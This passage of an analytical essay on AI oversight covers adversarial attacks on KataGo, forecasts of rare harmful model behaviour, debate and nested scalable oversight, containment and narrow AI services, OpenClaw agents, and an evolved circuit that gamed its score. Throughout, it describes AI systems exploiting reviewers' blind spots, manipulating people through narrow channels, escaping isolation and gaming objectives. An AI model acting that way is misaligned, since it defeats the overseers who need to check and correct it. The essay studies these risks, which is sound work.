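KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by training it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a defended version. The developers added positions from the new attacks, but another attacker won 56% of its games against a later version that used 65,536 steps of search per move. The extra training helped, since the original KataGo had lost even more often. Still, a human could easily handle the shapes that beat the defended versions.

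These games also undermine the inference about surprising moves. KataGo blundered when it ignored a threat to its loop, but a spectator who trusted its strength would have assumed that it had seen something better elsewhere. The club player was right to fear Deep Blue's rook move only if Deep Blue evaluated that position more accurately than he did, and great overall strength doesn't guarantee this in every position.

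Most opponents will never find such a weakness. Stockfish is rated about 3700, compared with a human record of 2882, and it beats people even though they can easily recognise some drawn positions that it misjudges. A forecast that KataGo will win is very reliable against an opponent chosen at random, but much less reliable against one that has searched for a way to beat it.

Humanity might conceivably find a trick like this against a hostile superintelligence. But the program that beat KataGo could practise against it repeatedly while KataGo stayed the same, and people might not get a second attempt. The games also suggest that overseers of an agent with good goals can't be sure of the result just from knowing its aim, because someone else may be looking for the agent's blind spots.

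### Forecasts from samples

Overseers can also sample an AI's behaviour and extrapolate from it to forecast what the AI will do, without any theory of its goals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests. For example, if each request had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a thousand tests would almost certainly find none, but a million requests would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

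Jones and colleagues estimate *p*, the chance that a particular request elicits a particular behaviour, by asking the model the same thing many times or by reading the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. They then convert *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that score above a threshold *ψ* falls roughly in a straight line as *ψ* rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger sample.

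Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst request in 100 has a one-in-10<sup>6</sup> chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and extending the line shrinks it by another third each time the sample grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 would then have about a one-in-460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests without seeing the behaviour would still have good reason to worry.

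Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, which meant requests for information about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested multiple-choice questions in which the model could choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Their average error in predicting the highest probability of a bad choice was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when developers most need a forecast.

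These forecasts are about larger numbers of similar requests. Jones and colleagues assume that the tests and the later requests come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They warn that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may start using it in new settings. Forecasting continuously while people use the model would help, because developers could keep updating the sample. But the method, like tests for dangerous abilities, covers only behaviour that somebody has already named, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas.

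Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested their forecasts on unfamiliar material in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The work later appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Zhou and colleagues wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. A language model then rated 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to 5+.

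Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on these questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning but only 2 in social science will probably fail a question that requires level 1 in logic and level 4 in social science, however good its average score is. To forecast results, they trained a separate predictor for each model, using the ratings of questions the model had already tried.

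The researchers scored each predictor by how often it gave better odds to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would do this half the time. On average, the predictors did it 84% of the time for familiar kinds of question, 81% for tasks they hadn't seen and 75% for whole benchmarks they hadn't seen. On the unseen benchmarks, the predictors' accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

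Zhou and colleagues think this decline is mainly due to gaps in their data, because 63 tasks can't cover every combination of demands. They expect broader coverage to improve the forecasts, which is plausible for exam-style questions. Covering the real world in the same way seems harder, and their collection includes few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt to what happens. The scales also forecast only whether a model will succeed, not how. For example, a forecast that an agent will probably win a chess game doesn't show whether it will win by playing brilliantly or by bribing the referee.

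## The view that overseers can check plans they could not have found

People often judge work they couldn't have produced. An editor who could never write a good thriller can still notice that the murderer's alibi makes no sense. If overseers can judge an agent's plans in the same way, they don't have to think of its options themselves. The agent submits a plan and carries it out only if they approve it.

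Paul Christiano made a well-known case for this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't verify the most important things an AI might propose, such as contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in research and development, checking is much easier than finding in virtually every domain. When a reader asked for five or ten examples from different fields, he replied that it was true essentially all the time, though he had worked in only a few fields. Checking is one of more than 20 points on which he disagrees with Yudkowsky in the post, and he says it isn't part of his central hopes for alignment.

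Christiano also doubted that AI systems would be as alien as Yudkowsky expected. He thought they might understand much the same things as people, only slightly better, or even understand less but think much faster. An agent like that would mostly find plans that people could have found with more time. Its overseers would then seldom face a plan that, like the air conditioner, depended on facts they didn't know.

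### Factoring a number

Suppose someone wants to know which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. They could divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. But if somebody suggests 89 and 97, they can confirm the answer with a single multiplication.

This difference grows enormously with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes. Multiplying them by the method taught in schools takes about a million small multiplications, which a computer can do in a split second. Recovering them from their product by trying to divide it by each prime could take more than 10<sup>996</sup> attempts. Better methods exist, but finding the factors is still practically impossible, and Internet security depends on this.

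A person who checks the factors by multiplying them doesn't have to trust whoever supplied them. The multiplication is equally conclusive whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a hostile AI. This makes checking very attractive to overseers, who may not know their agent's goals.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives more everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check. Engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. The website is a weaker example, though, because a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords securely.

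### Wentworth's objection

NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people get their intuition about checking from NP and apply it too widely. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show how easy checking is for problems in general.

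Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than finding one. For example, it is easy to write a program that prints one word and stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. One reply is that overseers can reject any program if they can't tell whether it will stop, and ask for a simpler one. This is a good reply for safety, but it limits the agent to ideas its overseers can follow, which may exclude its best ones.

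A more practical example is a contractor who delivers a large piece of code for an app. The customer wants to know whether it does what they asked and whether it has security holes. Software tools can prove such things, but first the customer has to state exactly what they want in a formal language, which may take as much work as writing the code. Reviewing code can also be harder than writing it, because a programmer can stick to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to understand whatever methods the contractor used.

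In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreement with Christiano came from this issue. He wrote that if he assumed checking solutions was generally easy, his views on AI would mostly look like Christiano's. Some commenters thought he had misread the claim, which was that checking a solution is *easier* than finding one, not that it is easy. One said he didn't much care about unnoticed flaws in his refrigerator unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another said Christiano himself thinks it is hard to verify whether somebody is good at their job.

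The commenters' version is more believable but less useful to overseers. It helps a shopper decide whether to buy a refrigerator or build one. An overseer has to decide whether a plan is safe to carry out, so the check has to be good enough in absolute terms, not just easier than devising the plan. If a plan would take people ten years to devise and one year to check, checking is ten times easier, but an overseer with only an afternoon still can't do it.

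### Reading the consequences off a plan

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list that Christiano was answering, Yudkowsky argues against relying on checks. His reason is that an AI's outputs pass through the real world before they have their full effects, and people don't know enough about the world to tell from an output whether those effects will be good. He applies this to a "pivotal act", his term for an action large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He claims that no output of an advanced AI is both powerful enough to do this and something people could check beforehand so that they could use it safely.

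He reasons that if people could already carry out such an act, they wouldn't need the AI. The plan must therefore use something the AI has worked out and people haven't, even if it is only that this series of actions leads to the desired result. He argues that people who lack that knowledge can't work out all the plan's other results either. He adds that they couldn't be sure of doing so even if the plan came from a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

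Yudkowsky infers too quickly that people who didn't know a plan would work can't work out what it does. A person who couldn't factor 8,633 can still confirm that it is 89 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers. A plan can likewise be new to its overseers and contain nothing they don't understand. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds when a plan depends on facts that people don't know, but he hasn't shown that every useful plan depends on such facts.

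He is more convincing about the real world. Someone checking a pair of factors only has to multiply them, which requires no information beyond the numbers themselves. The consequences of a real-world plan also depend on things outside the plan. Suppose an agent advises a hospital to buy a medicine from a cheaper supplier. A pharmacist can compare the prices, look up the supplier's licence and test a sample. But the old supplier may stop making the medicine when it loses the hospital's order, leaving the hospital without a backup if the new supplier fails. The agent may have foreseen this and left it out, or may not have thought of it. To notice the danger, the pharmacist has to know something about the old supplier's business that isn't in the plan.

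Christiano and Yudkowsky may also have different kinds of checking in mind. Researchers and engineers usually test a new design as well as reading it, for example by running an engine on a test bench or giving a drug to volunteers. A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. Christiano's experience of research and development therefore supports checking by experiment, whereas Yudkowsky is talking about what people can establish before a plan is carried out. Experiments are a good answer to him when failures are small and show up quickly, but they help much less when the harm is slow or when people couldn't recover from the first failure.

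The two also disagree about how much any single output has to achieve. Christiano rejects the idea that safety depends on a pivotal act. He expects well-behaved AI systems to reduce the danger gradually, for example by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. People could check each of these modest contributions more easily than one world-changing plan, but there would be many to check, and reviewers would make mistakes.

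Yudkowsky points out that these mistakes are regular enough to predict, so a system trained to win people's approval can learn to exploit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in 20 is harmful, and that reviewers approve 98% of the sound plans and 10% of the harmful ones. About one approved plan in 190 will be harmful. If the system learns what reviewers tend to miss, so that they approve 80% of its harmful plans, the figure rises to about one in 24, even though the system is no more likely to produce a harmful plan and the reviewers are just as careful.

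### Using AI to judge AI

Overseers can have help with checking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight as research on procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker system may be a person, a smaller AI model or a person with an AI assistant.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to evaluate the code because they are bad at finding subtle bugs. But if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. This helps only with the bugs the second model reports. If it reports none, the overseer still has to decide how far to trust that model.

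Debate is meant to give the second model an incentive to report problems. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose the question is whether a 10,000-line program ever deletes customer records. The judge couldn't read the whole program, but the system arguing that it does delete them can point to line 4,120. If the other system replies that the program never reaches that line, they can argue about the one condition that determines whether the line runs, and the judge only has to understand that condition. Supporters of debate hope that a false claim will have a weak point somewhere and that a capable opponent will find it.

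Debate could also help with the hospital's medicine, since an opponent who knew about the old supplier's finances could bring them up. The judge would then have to decide whether the prediction was right, which is much less clear-cut than checking a line of code.

In another method, self-critique, a model criticises its own answers to help people evaluate them. In recursive reward modelling, models trained to predict human preferences give feedback that helps train more capable models, and the process repeats. Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation test whether a strong model can outperform the weaker model whose answers it was trained on.

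Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They built a framework that calculates the probability of successful oversight from the abilities of the two, and tested it on a modified version of Nim, a simple game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. They also had AI systems play four oversight games: Debate, Backdoor Code, Wargames and Mafia, a party game about identifying hidden enemies. For each game, they fitted a curve relating performance to general ability.

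Engels and colleagues used these curves to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more of them, and every stage has to succeed. Four stages that each succeeded 90% of the time would all succeed only about 66% of the time. They worked out how many stages would give the best chance of success.

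They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. At a gap of 400 points, the success rates of nested oversight were:

| Game | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Under the standard formula, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9%. The overseers in Wargames and Backdoor Code did little better, though the comparison is rough because the gap here is in general ability rather than skill at the particular game. Overseers in Debate did far better but still failed almost half the time. Success rates fell further against stronger systems.

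These percentages were calculated from fitted curves, so they depend on the curves continuing to hold. Four games are also a small sample, and people may design better procedures. Still, the spread from 9.4% to 51.7% suggests that the choice of procedure matters a great deal. This is somewhat encouraging for researchers working on debate, but offers little reassurance to an overseer who needs to catch a dangerous plan the first time.

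Yudkowsky also objects to using one AI to check another. He argues that if both become able to reason reliably about each other's code, they may cooperate at people's expense. For example, an AI that designs a dangerous machine might commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves the design. He says human-level minds could not make this particular bargain, because the checker has to verify the commitment. The objection is therefore more a reason to doubt that AI checkers would keep working for superintelligent systems than a reason not to use them now.

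### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on a judge's opinion or a second AI's honesty. A mathematician can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a formal language, and a computer program will check that each step follows from the previous ones. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write them as 2*m* and 2*n* and add them to get 2(*m* + *n*). Checking this proof doesn't require knowing why the result matters. The program can also check a proof thousands of steps long that no person has read. Alice's theorem-prover on the Moon relied on the same kind of check.

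According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. In some cases, the system has produced a complete verified proof for an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours. Mathematicians write the explanation afterwards, so the proof is checked before people understand it.

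Without such a check, even experts and developers can be wrong about a proof. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that it is hard to establish whether such attempts are correct without expert review. Experts found a mistake in one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about. After their feedback, the company thought at least five attempts were likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

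On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published far more mathematics, releasing 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI published Lean versions of many proofs and promised more. It warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

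On 7 October, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Proof checkers catch errors like a wrong sign, but only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. If each family has one main result, about 156 results had a machine-checkable proof and 216 did not.

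People have to check the remaining results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, experts typically need months or even years to review a major result, so people may take much longer to check one of these proofs than the model took to find it. This doesn't contradict Christiano's claim if he was comparing a person who checks a proof with a person who tries to find it, since a mathematician might have worked on the same problem for a lifetime without success. But overseers have to keep pace with the agent, so as AI systems get faster at finding things, human checking can become the slow part even if it gets no harder.

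A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this is the statement they meant. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true, because there are none, and a careless translation into Lean can make a hard problem trivial in the same way. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Still, reading a short statement carefully is much less work than reading a hundred-page proof.

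### What has a proof checker outside mathematics

Some practical tasks come close to mathematics. A computer can check that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once and gives every driver a long enough break, however strange the timetable looks and whatever produced it. But the check covers only the listed requirements. If nobody thought to require a connection with the last ferry, the timetable can pass and still leave passengers stranded.

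Programmers can check software in a similar way when its purpose is easy to state exactly. They can prove, for example, that a sorting program always puts names in alphabetical order and never loses one. It is much harder to state exactly what a customer-service program should do. Most developers use tests instead, which show how a program behaves only in the cases they tried.

Engineers often rely on simulators, which are less conclusive than proofs because a simulator can be wrong about the world. The physicists who searched for new gravitational-wave detectors knew enough to notice when a design exploited an error in their simulator. A more capable designer might exploit an error that the simulator's users didn't know about.

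Much of the work people would like to give an agent, such as negotiating a contract, hiring staff or running an advertising campaign, has no equivalent of a proof checker. The result depends on how other people react, and the overseers may disagree about what counts as a good result. They can check whether the agent reached a stated target, but the target may leave out what they care about most.

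Overseers can still use exact checks on parts of a plan. Suppose an agent manages a charity's payments. No program can prove that its grants are wise, but a simple one can check that every payment goes to an account on an approved list and that the day's total stays below £5,000. The overseers could then limit how much money a bad plan would cost them without understanding the plan, provided the agent had no other way to spend the charity's money.

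## The view that an agent's options can be kept narrow

The charity's £5,000 limit holds however strange the agent's plan is, because enforcing it doesn't require anyone to judge the plan. If overseers could put limits like this on everything an agent does, the options they had never thought of would matter much less. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can get the benefits of superintelligence from systems that each do a limited job. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the world already limits what a clever system can achieve, and that people can add more limits.

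### Services instead of a single mind

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services rather than one mind with its own goals, which people tend to picture because human minds are the intelligence they know best. Drexler starts from the AI that companies already sell, such as translation, speech recognition and Internet search. Each of these services delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He expects such services to reach superhuman levels and to include one that develops new services on request. Together, they could then do almost anything people wanted. Some would act in the physical world, for example by driving a car or running a laboratory experiment, but no single service would need all the abilities in the collection.

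Translation is his main example. The system receives a text, outputs a translation, and is done. An excellent translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to choose words. It could know far more about the world than its overseers and still have no option except to output a text.

Curing cancer is a harder case. Nate Soares warned that a superintelligence with this goal might steal resources, harm the biosphere by building robotic laboratories, or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research isn't naturally one task. One system might model a protein, another design an experiment and a third compare the costs of competing projects, and kidnapping someone wouldn't help any of them do its job. Doctors, patients and regulators would still have a say.

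Drexler also thinks a service would tend to stay within its job. A system can't use information it never received, or pass it on to another system. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. He adds that competition rewards speed and low cost, so a system that used computing power for anything outside its job would lose out to one that didn't.

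This argument about resources gives a good reason to expect that a system won't daydream, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't cheat. Drexler claims only that a system won't do things that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to its objective. That doesn't rule out bribing a referee, which is relevant to winning, or Eurisko's rule that added its own name to the list of discoverers, which used almost no resources. A service with a narrow job may still find an option its overseers never considered, if the job gives it the means.

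The point about missing information has also weakened. One general model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, because developers trained it on text about almost everything. Drexler wrote in *AI Prospects* in 2025 that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role", which suggests that a general model can still have a limited place in a larger system. But overseers would then be relying on the limits of that role, such as the tools and time the model gets, rather than on gaps in its knowledge.

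### Dividing up a project

Drexler restated his view around the start of 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He describes a large project in which several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems each carry out part of the chosen plan, with a fixed budget and defined authority, and monitors report problems so that people can revise the plan. Human organisations already work like this, and have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything involved.

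He accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unlimited goal would probably try to gain resources and protect itself. He denies that high ability requires such a goal, since finishing an assignment on time and within budget is a limited goal.

Combining services can create too many options to review, which is the problem that dividing the work was supposed to solve. Suppose one service finds people's addresses, another writes persuasive letters and a third makes payments, and each has 100 options. An overseer might just manage to review 100 options, but a chain of all three services has 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. Some of those chains would amount to bribing a referee, which none of the services could do alone.

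Drexler recognised in 2019 that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and he found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thought people would probably build general agents as well, unless someone actively prevented it. He argues that people could do without such agents, even if they build them anyway.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor focus less on how people build AI than on what happens when it interacts with the rest of the world. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the Internet as normal technologies. They offer this view as a description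 of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates capability, or how well a system can do things, from power, or how much it can change the world around it. According to a summary of the paper, human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. For example, a clerk who knows the combination to a safe can open it, while a more intelligent thief with no tools can't. An AI's power likewise depends on what people connect it to.

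Whether an agent's options can be kept narrow also depends on the capabilities of others. Drexler discusses Nick Bostrom's idea of "superpowers" in fields such as hacking and strategic planning. An AI has a superpower in a field only if its ability there substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that would overwhelm today's defences might have no superpower in a world where the defenders had equally capable AI.

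Overseers may be able to work around uncontainability by separating an agent's capability from its power. They can sometimes list what an agent has access to, even though they may not be able to list everything it could think of. Under the computer security rule of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its job requires. Other safeguards include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong.

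A list of permitted actions firmly limits what an agent can achieve only when every item on it is narrow. A £5,000 spending limit is narrow, but permission to send email is not, because an email's effects depend on who reads it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption to give people time. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In a slide presentation for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" and expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades. If adoption is that slow, many failures would come to light while AI still had little authority.

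In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI may spread slowly but rejects the claim that people can control it without a technical breakthrough. If one is needed, slow adoption only gives researchers more time to find it.

One person can also adopt an AI agent much faster than a whole economy does. A law firm may take years to approve an agent, but one of its lawyers can give an agent her email password in a minute. The firm's overseers need to know what that particular agent can access, and they can't learn this from the average speed of adoption.

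### When somebody reads the output

An AI with a very narrow output channel may still be able to do a great deal if there is a person at the other end. A fire alarm has only two states, on and off, but it can empty a building because people act on what they know about fires. Drexler's translator can only output a text, but people will read that text, and human psychology is a rich domain.

Yudkowsky wrote *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about a message in flickering starlight, partly to dispute the idea that little data must mean little knowledge. He accepts that there is a limit, because each new bit can be expected to rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But repeated halving narrows the possibilities quickly. If each question halves the remaining people, 33 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out anyone on Earth, since 2<sup>33</sup>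 is about 8.6 billion. The first frame of the story's message has about as many bits as the plain text of a novel. Yudkowsky compares the limit to that on a supernova's power, which is also bounded but far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

Most real data falls well below this limit. Twenty photographs of the same wall contain little more information than one, and no number of them would reveal the owner's name. Yudkowsky's story is also fiction, and its characters decode the message partly because he wrote it that way.

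The story is more useful on persuasion than on physics. The senders mean the channel for teaching, but people also use it to learn how to manipulate them. When the senders try to teach humanity a sign for "rock", people infer that the senders aren't very bright. They work out how such creatures might have evolved and what might persuade them, and they pretend to be stupid so that the senders won't notice. Humanity needs only about thirty of the senders' minutes to learn their psychology and persuade them to allow Internet access.

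In the story, though, humanity thinks much faster than the senders. Half a billion years pass on Earth during three of the senders' days, so people have almost 2,000 years to think for every second the senders experience. An AI with a smaller speed advantage would get less out of each message. The story is therefore a good reason not to trust a channel just because it is narrow, but it doesn't show how narrow a channel must be for overseers to trust it.

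### Scoring an adviser

Drexler's answer to manipulation is to change what an AI adviser gets credit for. Suppose the adviser scores points for the results of its advice, and nothing when the client ignores it. Its expected score for a plan *a* is then

P(client accepts *a*) × V(*a*)

where V(*a*) is how good the result will be if the client follows the plan. Suppose a plan is worth 100 points, and the client has a 40% chance of accepting it after hearing about its risks. The expected score is 40. If the adviser hides the risks and the chance of acceptance rises to 90%, the expected score rises to 90. An adviser that learns to maximise this score will learn to manipulate its clients.

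Drexler would score only V(*a*), the result if the client follows the advice. The plan then earns 100 points whether or not the adviser mentions the risks, so the adviser gains nothing by hiding them.

This removes the motive for manipulation, but it doesn't supply a motive for honesty, since the adviser isn't penalized for hiding the risks. It also requires a good estimate of V(*a*) that includes side effects. When advisers compete for customers, acceptance matters again whatever score their developers used in training, because the most appealing adviser wins the most business. Drexler expects the most appealing advice to often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

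### Nearer 20% or 80%

Yudkowsky sets two requirements for isolating an AI that only answers questions. The restrictions must keep the richness of human psychology out of its reach, and the ways it can still affect the outside world must be too limited to include any interesting options. He then asks whether the most confidence anyone could reasonably have that they had contained an AI, under the best conditions and with no rich output channels, is closer to 20% or 80%, but he doesn't answer.

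Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has harmful goals, regardless of whether its isolation works. If overseers can be 80% confident in the isolation, the chance that the AI has harmful goals and isn't contained is 2%. If they can be only 20% confident, it is 8%. Isolation is worth having as a backup in either case, but even 2% is far too high when the harm could be a catastrophe, so isolation can't be the only safeguard.

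Anyone who accepts Arbital's one-in-three claim will find 80% hard to justify for any superintelligence less restricted than Alice's theorem-prover.

Drexler doesn't expect isolation to be much of an option, because he thinks the ability to develop advanced AI will spread too widely for anyone to keep such systems isolated. He relies instead on limited tasks and on AI systems that check one another. Yudkowsky's figure, whatever its value, applies to a system with no rich output channel, but many of Drexler's services would have one because they would talk to customers all day.

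### What customers choose

One of Drexler's chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He argues that people want cars driven and spacecraft designed, and that services can do this without a general agent. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored.

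The open-source software OpenClaw gives some early evidence on whether an agent's options can be kept narrow. According to *Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, it connects language models to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. Such agents increasingly have direct access to files, browsers and outside services, so they carry out actions instead of just describing them.

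OpenClaw acts through add-ons called skills, which let it read files, browse the web or run commands. Unlike a normal app, it decides on its own when to use them (Fortune, 2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in the same article that people could give it more authority than they realise. Least privilege requires somebody to decide what access a job needs, and these users may not know what access they have granted.

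R&D World (2026) reports that scans found hundreds of OpenClaw installations exposed to the Internet without authentication. The article also describes employees who use AI tools that their employers can't see or control. These employees don't wait for their organisations to adopt the technology, which weakens the protection that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from slow adoption. The article adds that OpenAI's backing could bring such agents to a mainstream audience.

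These reports don't show how most people use OpenClaw, because a scan for exposed installations won't find the careful users. The software also improved. A version released in February 2026 addressed more than 40 security flaws, and its changes included lists of permitted hosts, a form of whitelist. This is much how one would expect a normal technology to develop, although the fixes came after people had already given it access. (Setting limits is also no guarantee that they will hold: in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.)

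Even ordinary jobs can create demand for broad access. To book a trip, an assistant needs the traveller's calendar, email and payment card. Access could be split among three services, but whatever coordinates them could then use all three. The traveller could approve every step, but would then be doing part of the work. A product that asks for broad access once is more convenient than one that asks repeatedly, so competition favours it even when every job is small.

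Drexler's account of competitive pressure doesn't quite cover someone who gives an agent their inbox to avoid a chore. He expects people to hand over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, and to keep the slow, important ones because they have time to choose among the options an AI suggests. The person handing over their inbox isn't trying to outpace a rival or settle a strategy.

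### Whether useful work fits

A builder who relies on narrow options has to show that the system can do useful work within a domain small enough for people to hold in mind. The builder has to consider the system's outputs, their effects on the people who read them, and what other services can do with them. A program that draws up railway timetables could plausibly meet this standard. A program that translates medical leaflets is a harder case, because a small change of emphasis could alter what thousands of patients do. A personal assistant with an email account and a bank card falls far short of the standard.

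Critics who think narrow systems can't do the work also have to show that. The popularity of broad access isn't enough evidence, because people may grant it even when they could easily restrict it. The critics need examples of valuable work that fails when each system has only the access its task requires, or that succeeds only when somebody combines the systems into something as hard to contain as a general agent.

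Researchers could test whether narrow services can replace a broad agent by using them to repeat 100 jobs that people now give to one. If 95 still succeeded with little extra effort, broad access would be mostly a convenience, and employers or regulators could restrict it without losing much. If only 40 succeeded, the commercial pressure to allow broad access would be much harder to resist.

One such test wouldn't settle the matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, and they find it strange that a single product release would change anyone's view of where AI is going. The same caution applies to OpenClaw. Researchers would have to test many kinds of work and repeat the tests as general agents improved, because people who keep their agents narrow give up more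 with each new job that only a broad agent can do.

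## What AI systems have done outside the tasks they were set

Restricting an agent's access has drawbacks, so overseers have reason to ask whether agents with wider access ever use it in ways nobody intended. It also matters whether the people closest to an agent predict these uses, because they can then block or watch for them. More than thirty years of experiments provide evidence on both questions, and the earliest involved programs that couldn't reason.

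### The oscillator that was really a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the blind search that produced a radio instead of a clock circuit. The engineer Paul Layzell ran the experiment to find a circuit that oscillated steadily 25,000 times a second without capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. A computer generated designs, set up each one on a board of ten transistors joined by electronic switches, and measured the output. It then combined and varied the best designs to make the next generation.

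The computer scored each circuit with this formula:

*a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* is its average frequency, *k* is a constant, and *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 measurements over two milliseconds. A strong signal that stayed at the target frequency scored best. Layzell rewarded strength even when the signal was only noise, because random circuits rarely oscillate and the search needed something to improve on at the start.

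Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency changed abruptly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, and the waves stayed steady for the two milliseconds used for scoring. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

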